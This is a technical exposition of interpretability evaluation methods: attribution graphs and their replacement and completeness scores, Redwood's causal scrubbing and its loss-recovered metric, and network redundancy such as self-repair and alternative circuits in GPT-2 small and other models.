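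Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded very easy predictions.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses similar graphs, notes that the match holds only for the given input, because the added errors are specific to it.

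With attention and normalisation fixed, the effect of one feature on the input of another is linear. It equals the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. An attribution graph has an arrow for each of these effects and four kinds of nodes:

- the tokens of the prompt
- the active features
- the errors added back at each layer and position
- the candidate output tokens

For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote words with matching initials, and these lead to features that promote "DAG".

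### How much a graph leaves unexplained

Error nodes have no incoming arrows and no interpretation, so their contribution is unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how large it is. They take the absolute value of every arrow's weight and rescale the weights into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled weights, then A + A² + A³ + … gives the total influence of each node on every other, over paths of one step, two steps and so on.

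The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average fraction of a node's incoming influence that does not come directly from errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error, and the feature gets 75% of its own input from the prompt and 25% from another error. Errors compound along a path in the replacement score, so it is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The completeness score instead averages the 80% and the 75%, so it lies between them.

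Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 for one example graph, which traces why the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. Paths through separate transcoders tend to be longer, so errors can enter at more points.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports averages for a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. The researchers trained four cross-layer transcoders on it, which differ in how they limit the number of active features, and scored them on the same 100 prompts.

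| Limit on active features | Active features per token | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty during training | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| The same number in every layer | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| One total for a whole training batch | 289 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| One total per token, shared among layers | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

These graphs leave 38% to 42% of the influence on the output unexplained, as measured by the replacement score. The model predicted the next token correctly on all the prompts used, and graphs of unusual text can leave much more unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

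The graphs that people read leave out more, because a full graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and lowers completeness by about 20%. In one acronym example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87 and one with 55 nodes had 0.70. The diagrams in the paper are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues give no completeness score for them because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

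The replacement score uses absolute values, so it measures gross influence, and a score of 60% doesn't mean that features produce 60% of the logit. If features add 6 to a logit and errors subtract 4, the net result is 2. The features then have 60% of the gross influence but contribute 300% of the net result.

The score is also not a recovered fraction. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) calls both scores sufficiency metrics, but computing them does not involve deleting the errors and running what remains. Doing that would be closer to running the full replacement model, which often predicts a different token than the original model does.

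The score also depends on the choice of units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from a model's own MLP neurons, and with all the neurons included the replacement score is 1.0 because there is nothing to reconstruct, but nobody understands the model any better. The score also rises when more features are active. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, the transcoder with the training penalty reconstructed the MLPs worst but had the second-highest replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active features.

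### What a graph takes as fixed

Neither score counts the attention patterns as unexplained, although the graph takes them as given. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but it does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the text around option B without showing how the model identified that option as correct.

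In the indirect object circuit, such a graph would give the S-inhibition heads no credit for redirecting the name movers. Even with no errors, it could therefore omit the step that determines whether the model outputs "Mary" or "John".

Graphs also normally show only active features, so they leave out any feature that matters because something has switched it off. Ameisen and colleagues found this with "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name.

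### Checking a graph by intervention

Since the local replacement model may work differently from the original, Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs in the original model. They multiply a group of features by some factor, often −1, write the change into the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and let the later layers respond while the attention patterns stay fixed. They check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

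In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path handles the last digit and others handle the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The size was still right, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when by the same reasoning the last digit should have been 2, from 6 + 6.

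Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. Influence over all paths also predicted an ablation's effect on the output better than direct arrows to the output did, which suggests that attribution limited to direct contributions misses important effects.

These tests are only partly independent of the graph because, with attention patterns fixed, the intervention nearly guarantees the direct effects. They mainly test whether the later effects follow. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the responses one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew over later layers, especially in the size of the response.

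Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so the experimenters had to set them to negative multiples of their normal activations. They suspect the features capture only part of each mechanism. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction in which each feature pushes the output than of the percentage it controls.

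## Causal scrubbing: testing a whole explanation

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, tests a complete explanation of a behaviour, including what information each part of the network carries. Ablation and patching can show that a head affects the output. Scrubbing also tests a description of what the head does, such as "this head encodes whether the string starts with an open parenthesis". If that description is right, the head's activation on one string should be interchangeable with its activation on any other string that starts the same way. The experimenter makes all such swaps at once and measures how well the network still performs.

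### What an explanation has to specify

In *Causal scrubbing*, an explanation consists of

- G, a graph of the network
- I, a smaller graph whose nodes are features that people can understand, such as "the counts are equal"
- c, a mapping that pairs each node of I with a node of G, so that every arrow in I has a counterpart in G

The explanation implies that any node of G without a counterpart in I is irrelevant to the behaviour. Experimenters can redraw G as long as the new graph computes the same function. For example, they can split a head's output into its component along one direction and a remainder, so that they can make a claim about that component alone.

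The mapping pairs nodes but does not specify how an activation encodes a feature, so scrubbing tests only whether inputs that share a feature value are interchangeable for the network. For example, a part that detects even numbers passes the same test as one that detects odd numbers.

### The algorithm

Suppose a network receives two whole numbers from 1 to 4, x and y, and should output "yes" if x is even and y is greater than 2. All 16 inputs are equally likely. Part A reads x, part B reads y, part C adds the two numbers, and part D produces the output. The explanation is that A computes whether x is even, B computes whether y is greater than 2, D outputs "yes" if both are true, and C doesn't affect the output.

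As in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' path patching, the experimenter gives every path from input to output its own copy of the input, which unfolds the graph into a tree. A component that feeds two later components appears twice in the tree, and its two copies can have different activations. The experimenter then

1. draws a random reference input and keeps its right answer for scoring,
2. starts at the output and, for each part that feeds it and has a partner in I, draws a random input that gives the partner the same value as the reference does,
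3. draws one more random input and uses it for all the parts that feed the output but have no partner,
4. treats each input from step 2 as a new reference and repeats steps 2 and 3 one level further back, until the tree reaches the network's inputs, and
5. computes the output from all these inputs and scores it against the answer kept in step 1.

The experimenter repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the results. With (2, 3) as the reference, one run of the example might look like this:

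| Part | Input drawn | Why the swap is allowed | What the part reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 4 is even, like 2 | Even |
| B | (1, 4) | 4 is greater than 2, like 3 | Greater than 2 |
| C | (3, 3) | C doesn't matter | 6 |

D outputs "yes", which is correct for (2, 3), even though A, B and C all ran on other inputs. The explanation is correct, so the scrubbed network gives the correct output every time.

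Now suppose the explanation wrongly describes A as computing whether x is greater than 2. With the same reference, A can run on an x of 1 or 2, so half the time it outputs "odd" and D wrongly answers "no". The answer is always right when y is 1 or 2, because D answers "no" whatever A outputs, but it is right only half the time when y is 3 or 4. Across all inputs, the scrubbed network is therefore wrong 25% of the time.

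Step 2 requires another input with exactly the same feature value, and real data may not contain one. Redwood's example is a claim about text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at 13, 46 and 234. The web probably contains only one such text, so there is no other input to swap in. The same requirement makes continuous features hard to test, because scrubbing does not allow swaps between inputs whose values are only nearly equal.

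### The percentage of loss recovered

Redwood converts the result into a percentage. If L is the average loss,

loss recovered = (L(shuffled) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(shuffled) − L(original))

To compute L(shuffled), the experimenter pairs each of the network's outputs with the right answer to a randomly chosen input. The formula has the same form as the recovered fraction, with L(shuffled) as the floor.

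In the example, the error rate can serve as the loss. The original network makes no errors, and a quarter of its answers are "yes", so shuffling its answers among the inputs would make 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 37.5%, of them wrong. The false explanation of A gives an error rate of 25%, so it recovers (37.5 − 25)/37.5, or 33%. But a network that ignored its input and always answered "no" would also be wrong 25% of the time, and so would recover the same 33%.

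Shuffling the answers gives a higher loss than an uninformed guess would, because the network is as confident as before but no longer right. *Causal scrubbing* defends this baseline in its appendix by arguing that the aim is to explain why the network makes its guesses. Someone who didn't know how the network works could propose only that its inputs and outputs are unrelated, and scrubbing under that hypothesis gives the shuffled loss. The paper also warns that the percentage can be negative or exceed 100% and "is not very meaningful as a fraction". Redwood uses it to help compare losses.

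### The parenthesis checker

Redwood first tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each and correctly classifies 99.99% of the random test strings. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of open and closed parentheses and if, reading from right to left, the open parentheses never outnumber the closed ones.

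Redwood's explanation makes three claims about the network:

- Claim 1: only three heads send important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 report whether the counts are equal and the string starts with an open parenthesis. Head 2.1 reports whether the right-to-left check succeeds.
- Claim 2: heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the position of the first parenthesis, where head 0.0 has recorded the proportion of open parentheses in the string.
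- Claim 3: head 2.1 combines separate results of the right-to-left check from every position.

In the table, the constant guess gives every string a 26% chance of being balanced, which is the proportion in the data.

| What is scored | Loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 91% | 93% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 87% | 88% |
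| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 88% | 84% |
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 82% | 72% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 74% | 87% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 61% | 0% |

The score falls as the explanation becomes more specific, because each added detail allows more swaps. Testing the full explanation mixes activations from up to 51 strings in a single run, 42 of them for head 2.1.

Redwood's original table didn't include the constant guess. One of the researchers added the comparison in a later comment, acknowledging that the full explanation's loss of 1.22 is worse than the 0.573 a constant guess would get. On Redwood's scale, that guess recovers 87% of the loss without using the string. The explanation with claims 1 and 2 does better by less than the margin of error.

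Scores on this scale are so high because the network is very confident. Shuffling makes 39% of its answers wrong, with an average loss of about 11 on each, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 1 in 60,000. These losses make the denominator very large, a problem Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also warn of with their path patching score.

Redwood replies that the full explanation is still informative. The scrubbed network stays confident when it is wrong, which greatly increases the loss, and the researcher expected that rescaling its outputs would make it much better than a constant guess. The accuracies support this. With shuffled answers counted as 0%, the full explanation recovers 54% of the accuracy and the constant guess recovers 33%, even though the constant guess has a better loss. A reader replied that results worse than a constant guess need very extensive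 justification before anyone else should care about them.

### Induction heads

Redwood's other experiment was on induction, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also studied. It used a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. If "Mr Dursley" appears earlier in the text, the model can complete "Mrs Durs" with "ley". The standard explanation is that a previous token head in the first layer lets an induction head in the second layer attend from the second "urs" to the token that followed the first "urs", and copy that token.

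The researchers tested this on web text, at tokens where induction often helps predict the next one. The model's loss there was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when they ran the two induction heads on unrelated text and left the rest of the model unchanged. They used this increase of 0.053 as the scale, so 0% means the induction heads contribute nothing and 100% means they contribute as much as usual.

Redwood tested the standard explanation's claims about the induction heads' queries, keys and values separately and together, then revised the explanation.

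| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds what first-layer heads pass on through their average attention to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Treats three first-layer heads as always attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

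The three heads in the last row attend to every copy of the current token, so their output is nearly the same as if they attended only to the current one. Leaving these heads and the previous token head intact raised the combined score to 91%, but Redwood preferred the 86% explanation because it gives more detail about how the heads work.

The 35% here and the 72% for the parenthesis checker can't be compared directly, because their baselines differ. A language model's loss with shuffled answers would almost certainly be far above 0.213. On the parenthesis checker's scale, even the standard explanation of induction would therefore score close to 100%.

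A few months later, one of the Redwood researchers wrote that it had been a substantial mistake to think they knew what "loss explained" meant. The researcher proposed using the score to search for explanations, but judging those explanations by how useful they are, for example in finding inputs that fool the network. The low scores were also one reason the group stopped working on interpretability.

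### False explanations with high scores

Averaging can hide mistakes in an explanation. Suppose a network adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and its answer is always 2 too high. Someone wrongly proposes that the network ignores the last number. Scrubbing replaces that number with a random 1 or −1, which changes the error to 0 in a quarter of cases and to 4 in another quarter, and leaves it at 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100%.

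A false explanation can even make a network look better than it is. In its appendix, *Causal scrubbing* describes a game in which a network is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the network cannot compute. In easy mode, a right answer gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right answer gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0 in both. The best strategy is to guess in easy mode, which averages 0.5 points, and to answer "I don't know" in hard mode. If both modes are equally common, the network averages 0.25 points.

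Suppose someone proposes that the network guesses in easy mode but gives the right answer in hard mode. For a hard input whose answer is 1, scrubbing can use any input to which the explanation assigns a 1. Half of these are other hard inputs, on which the network declines, and half are easy inputs on which it guessed 1. In hard mode, the scrubbed network is therefore right half the time and never wrong, so it averages 5 points. Its average in easy mode falls to 0.25, but its overall average rises to 2.625. With shuffled answers the average is −1.125, so the false explanation recovers 273%.

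One remedy is to compare the scrubbed and original outputs on each input instead of their averages. This would expose the errors in both examples. Redwood objects that an explanation would then have to account for random noise in the outputs as well as the network's performance. Replying to a reader, one of the researchers added that matching outputs don't guarantee a complete explanation either. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), a circuit with only the first term gives the same outputs. The objection about noise depends on what the experimenter wants to explain, but no test based on outputs alone can detect that the other two terms are missing.

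### Explanations that allow the same swaps

Scrubbing cannot distinguish explanations that allow the same swaps. If two features always occur together in the data, a detector for one also passes the test as a detector for the other. Features that usually occur together are nearly as hard to separate. In an early version of claim 1, heads 1.0 and 2.0 computed only whether the counts were equal. That version recovered 88%, and the researchers could see that it was incomplete only after they added the check on the first parenthesis and the score rose to 93%.

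An explanation can also be too vague for the test to reject. For example, "this part sorts the list" allows the same swaps whichever sorting method the network uses. Experimenters can make the explanation more specific by listing the intermediate steps of one method, and if the network uses another, the swaps will usually disrupt the network. But adding this detail does not raise the score, and the vaguest explanation, in which every part carries everything it receives, allows no swaps and always scores 100%.

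To address false explanations, Redwood proposes letting an adversary add details to an explanation. A swap is then allowed only if both the original explanation and the adversary's addition allow it. If no addition changes the score much, the explanation probably omits nothing important. In the hash game, the adversary would add that the network declines in hard mode. Hard inputs could then be swapped only with other hard inputs, and the average would return to 0.25.

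The test of the parenthesis checker also needed such an adversary. With an early version of claim 3, the explanation recovered 77%. The researchers then split the information reaching head 2.1 at each position into several pieces and drew each piece from a different string. This made the explanation more specific, which should have lowered the score, but the score rose to 84% because mixing the pieces diluted signals that the explanation didn't account for. An adversary could choose to draw the pieces from the same string, which would bring the score back to 77%.

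Redwood did not have a complete version of this procedure. An adversary may want to redraw the network as a graph incompatible with the original explanation's graph, and the researchers knew no way to combine the two. They also suspected that no efficient test can reject every false explanation.

### Scrubbing and causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. The experimenter intervenes on the detailed model and makes the corresponding intervention on the simple one. If the simple model is an exact abstraction, the results always correspond.

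In the example with two numbers, the experimenter could run the network on (2, 3) but give A its activation from (1, 1). If the explanation is correct, the network's answer should change from "yes" to "no". Causal scrubbing never runs this test, because it uses only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* points out that scrubbing uses the explanation only to choose inputs and never intervenes on the explanation itself.

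Few explanations of trained networks are exact, so the theory also defines degrees of faithfulness. The experimenter chooses a distribution of interventions, a measure of how similar the actual result is to the predicted one, and a statistic to summarise the similarities. *Causal Abstraction* defines the scrubbing version as the average score over random inputs and random scrubs, where a run scores 1 if its output is exactly as predicted and 0 otherwise.

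This number differs from Redwood's loss recovered. If the predicted output is the network's own normal output, the false explanation of A scores 75% instead of 33%, because three quarters of the answers stay the same. The false explanation of the adding network scores 50% instead of 100%, because the swap changes half of its answers. Scoring each run separately prevents errors from cancelling across inputs, but its baseline is also generous, since a network that always answered "no" would match 75% of the answers in the first example too.

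*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that neither approach is always stricter than the other. Only scrubbing always accepts the explanation in which every part carries everything. But scrubbing also unfolds the graph into a tree, which lets it mix more inputs in one run than interventions on the ordinary graph can, so it can reject explanations that those interventions would accept. The tree can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, which makes scrubbing slow. Jenner and colleagues note that a stricter test isn't automatically better, because passing it may require a larger explanation.

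### The share of one component

An explanation's score depends on how it describes its components, so the score doesn't measure those components' share of the output. The same three heads recovered 88% of the parenthesis checker's loss under one description and 93% under another. The extra 5 points came entirely from a better description of what two of the heads output.

Causal scrubbing can measure a component's share of the output if the experimenter specifies only which components matter, without describing what they compute. If everything matters except one component, scrubbing is just a resampling ablation of that component, and the fraction of the loss not recovered is a removal fraction. If only a circuit matters, and each part of it carries everything it receives, the score is a recovered fraction. The induction scores are close to recovered fractions because most of the claims are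 about which paths carry information, not what that information means.

Scrubbing can also test a component within a larger explanation. Under claims 1 and 2, Redwood replaced head 0.0's output on its paths to heads 1.0 and 2.0 with the output it gives on random strings. The score fell from 88% to 84%. This drop shows that the head's information matters on those paths, but it doesn't measure the head's share of the original network's performance, because the rest of the network was already running on mixed inputs and the experiment left out the head's other paths.

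The loss that an explanation fails to recover also can't be split into a fixed amount for each claim. Adding claim 2 to claim 1 raises the loss by 0.23, and adding claim 3 to claim 1 raises it by 0.38. Adding both raises it by 0.92, about 50% more than the sum. Redwood describes the losses as roughly additive because the losses for the two pairs, 0.53 and 0.68, add up to almost exactly the 1.22 for all three claims, but that sum counts claim 1's loss of 0.30 twice. Claim 2 therefore raises the loss by 0.23 if the experimenter adds it before claim 3 and by 0.54 if they add it afterwards.

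## Redundancy: backup components and alternative circuits

Removing two parts of a network together can do far more damage than removing each part separately. This is often because the network is redundant, meaning it has more than one way to produce the same output. Some redundant components are backups, which contribute little until an experimenter disables the component they can replace. Sometimes different subsets of the network can each produce the behaviour alone. Both kinds can make a removal fraction misleading, but they require different checks.

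### The Hydra effect

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small were an early example of redundancy. They take over much of the copying when an experimenter ablates the ordinary name movers. Ablating only the ordinary name movers therefore understates what they normally do, and ablating only the backups makes them look irrelevant. Wang and colleagues point out that this complicates the search for a complete circuit, because the structure researchers find depends on what they have already ablated.

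McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a much larger model, a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured how each layer affects the logit of the model's preferred next token. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to that logit, as in direct logit attribution. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recompute the later layers.

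For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 substantially increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this response after the Hydra, a mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

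Dropout could explain why a network has backups, because it trains the network to work when some of its parts are missing. Wang and colleagues suggested this explanation for GPT-2 small. But Chinchilla also self-repairs and was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although it may have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor backups in the same way.

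### Calculating self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit is 0.5, and ablating the head removes this effect. If no other component responded, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the head's direct effect.

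Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the correct token's logit rose after ablation. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect hardly predicted the result of ablation. Researchers therefore can't correct a removal fraction by adding back a fixed percentage for self-repair.

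Some of the 0.3 can come from layer normalisation, even if no later component changes what it writes. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual sum, so removing it tends to lower σ, the standard deviation that divides the sum, and everything left then counts for more. If σ′ is the value after the ablation,

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct effect

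If the original logit is 15, measured relative to the average logit, and σ/σ′ is 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. So a 2% change in scale can produce nearly all of the 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this as a rough indication because they had to cap the percentages for single tokens, which were often extreme.

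Another part of the measured self-repair can come from erasure neurons, which partly cancel what earlier components write. If the head adds 0.5 to the logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.3, the head's net contribution is 0.2. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.2. The formula again gives a self-repair of 0.3, although nothing has replaced the head.

| Source of the 0.3 | In the normal run | After the ablation |
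|---|---|---|
| Backup | A later head adds 0 | The later head adds 0.3 |
| Erasure | Later neurons subtract 0.3 | The neurons subtract 0 |
| Normalisation | The network divides the sum by σ | The network divides it by a smaller σ′ |

With a backup, the head supplies 0.5 in normal operation, and the ablation understates its contribution. With erasure, the ablation gives the right net figure, and the direct effect overstates it. An experimenter has to compare what the later components write before and after the ablation to tell the two cases apart.

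A few neurons often account for much of the erasure. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B and measured how the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP responded. In over 40% of cases, at least one neuron offset 10% or more of the head's direct effect. The neurons involved change with the prompt, so researchers can't ablate one fixed set of them along with the head. In Chinchilla, the response to an ablation came mainly from attention in earlier layers and from MLPs in later ones, and at layer 23 almost all of it was reduced erasure. Much of the apparent backup in these later layers is therefore the end of a cancellation that was already happening before the ablation.

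Even the backup name movers may not act only as backups, since Rushing and Nanda note that these heads sometimes copy names on more general text without any ablation. The heads also began to copy names when the researchers fed them the residual stream that the ordinary name movers read. One explanation is that an earlier component signals that a name is needed, and the first head able to supply it does so and cancels the signal. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. Consistent with this, adding the output of one head in GPT-2 Medium back into its own input reduced that head's direct effect. However, Rushing and Nanda have the informal impression that previous token heads and induction heads are not self-repaired.

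### Two circuits with few connections in common

Backup components become active after an ablation. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small also contains many circuits that are active in normal operation and can each do the same task. They used gradient descent to find a small set of connections that could solve the indirect object task while every other connection carried zeros. The search also rewarded sets whose removal made the network fail. They then searched for another set, penalizing reuse of connections from the first.

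| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the network's connections | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here is how often the right name gets a higher logit than the other name, so guessing would give 50%. The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in at least one of them (4.1%). Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%.

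If the accuracy expected from guessing counts as zero, each circuit has a recovered fraction of 100% and a removal fraction slightly above 100%. These fractions can't be shares of the network's accuracy, because the two circuits' shares would add up to at least 200%.

But removing A from GPT-2 small reduces accuracy to the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of B's connections remain. So A and B are not independent alternatives like the two parts of the toy network where either part is enough and removing one changes nothing. Either B depends on some of the connections it shares with A, or the rest of the network interferes with B when A is missing. The search also favoured this outcome by rewarding sets whose removal causes failure.

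The circuits have more in common when compared by component. Of the components that appear in at least one circuit, 64.2% appear in both. But each circuit uses about 70% of all components, so a large overlap is expected. The circuits differ mainly in which connections between these components they use.

Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches with the penalty. The resulting circuits averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. The researchers conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core, but those 11 connections scored over 90% when run alone. The other 900 or so connections in a typical circuit, which vary between circuits, therefore add less than ten percentage points.

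### A circuit of three connections

Starting from the 11 shared connections, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest set that still worked and found a chain of three. The first connection runs from the embedding to the first MLP, the second from that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and the third from head 10.7 to the output. With every other connection zeroed, the chain has an accuracy of 86.7%. They also removed the three connections from the otherwise intact network.

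| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% or 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that no single connection is indispensable. Removing any one connection gives a removal fraction close to zero, but removing any two makes the network do worse than guessing. Cutting one connection already stops a signal from passing along the chain, so the second cut must do its damage through other routes that use the same connections. A single connection may also matter more than these accuracies suggest, because accuracy could barely change even if the logit difference fell sharply.

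The three connections together are much harder to avoid. Removing them from the circuits found in earlier searches lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that excluded all three found no circuit more than 80% accurate. Such searches succeeded only when Chen and colleagues split the prompts by whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence. This split makes the task much easier, because a circuit can always output the first name, or always the second, without detecting which name repeats.

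### Whether the search finds circuits or constructs them

Wang and colleagues identified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which normally attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. If the two studies number the heads the same way, it is odd that the circuit gets its right answers from this head, which usually makes them less likely.

Zero ablation may explain why the three-connection circuit favors "Mary". The circuit supplies values to head 10.7 but nothing to its queries or keys, so the head can't single out "Mary" and should attend equally to every position. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the logit of every name it attends to would lower "John" about twice as much, leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, the search has built a new way to do the task from parts of the network. The circuit would be poor evidence of how the intact network predicts a name, since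 the head attends differently there.

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also found that the choice of replacement affects how much circuits vary. They also used ACDC, an automated search that removes a connection if doing so changes the network's predictions by less than a set threshold. They varied only the order in which ACDC considered the heads within each layer.

| Replacement | Average connections in a circuit | Connections in every circuit | Average accuracy |
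|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 353 | 174 | 90.8% |
| Zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 87.5% |

With activations from another prompt, about half of an average circuit appeared in every run. With zeros, only 14% did.

How much circuits overlap also depends on the search target. Circuits found by Edge Pruning, another search method, overlapped by at least 34% when they had to match the network's predictions over the whole vocabulary, but by as little as 6.4% when they only had to favour the right name. Edge Pruning didn't use zero ablation, so that can't be the whole reason that circuits differ.

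Chen and colleagues also give a counting argument for why different circuits must exist. There are more than 10^1,900 ways to choose 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections. If a test can distinguish far fewer results than that, many different sets must have nearly the same effect. For example, a test that records only which of two names ranks higher on each of 1,000 prompts has 2^1,000, or about 10^301, possible results. A test that distinguishes 100 levels of the logit difference on each prompt has 10^2,000 possible results, which is more than the number of sets, so counting no longer guarantees that any two sets match. The argument fits the finding that circuits vary more when they only have to rank the right name higher.

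The argument has weaknesses as an explanation of working circuits. It shows that some sets match one another but assumes that they also match the full network. It also treats the effects of connections as approximately additive, which is doubtful when an experimenter zeroes 96% of them. More importantly, it would apply equally to a large network that normally uses only one mechanism. A second working subset is therefore not enough to show that the network has a second mechanism.

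### One mechanism in many circuits

In very small networks, researchers can test every possible circuit instead of relying on a search that might favour particular ones. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using small MLPs that had learned logical functions of true-or-false inputs. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. So even when researchers test every candidate, a perfect score doesn't identify a unique circuit.

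*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether different circuits in larger networks carry out different computations. The researchers used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a copying task in which the model should predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They ran ACDC on prompts made of rare words, common words or a mixture, with three independent samples of each kind, and obtained 75 circuits.

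In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same kind of prompt. Yet across all five models, average accuracy hardly changed when the researchers tested circuits on prompts from another sample. Connections that ACDC had selected for only one kind of prompt helped 81% to 97% as much with the other kinds. In models above 70 million parameters, when the researchers swapped activations between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time.

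The paper concludes that there is one mechanism, and that ACDC chooses somewhat arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. If so, the set of connections common to every circuit is a poor measure of what the circuits share, because ACDC will sometimes leave out one of two interchangeable connections and sometimes the other, so neither will be in the common set. In the largest model, the connections that appeared for every kind of prompt recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, but those that appeared for most kinds recovered nearly all of it. Chen and colleagues' 20 searches could also have left interchangeable connections out of the common set.

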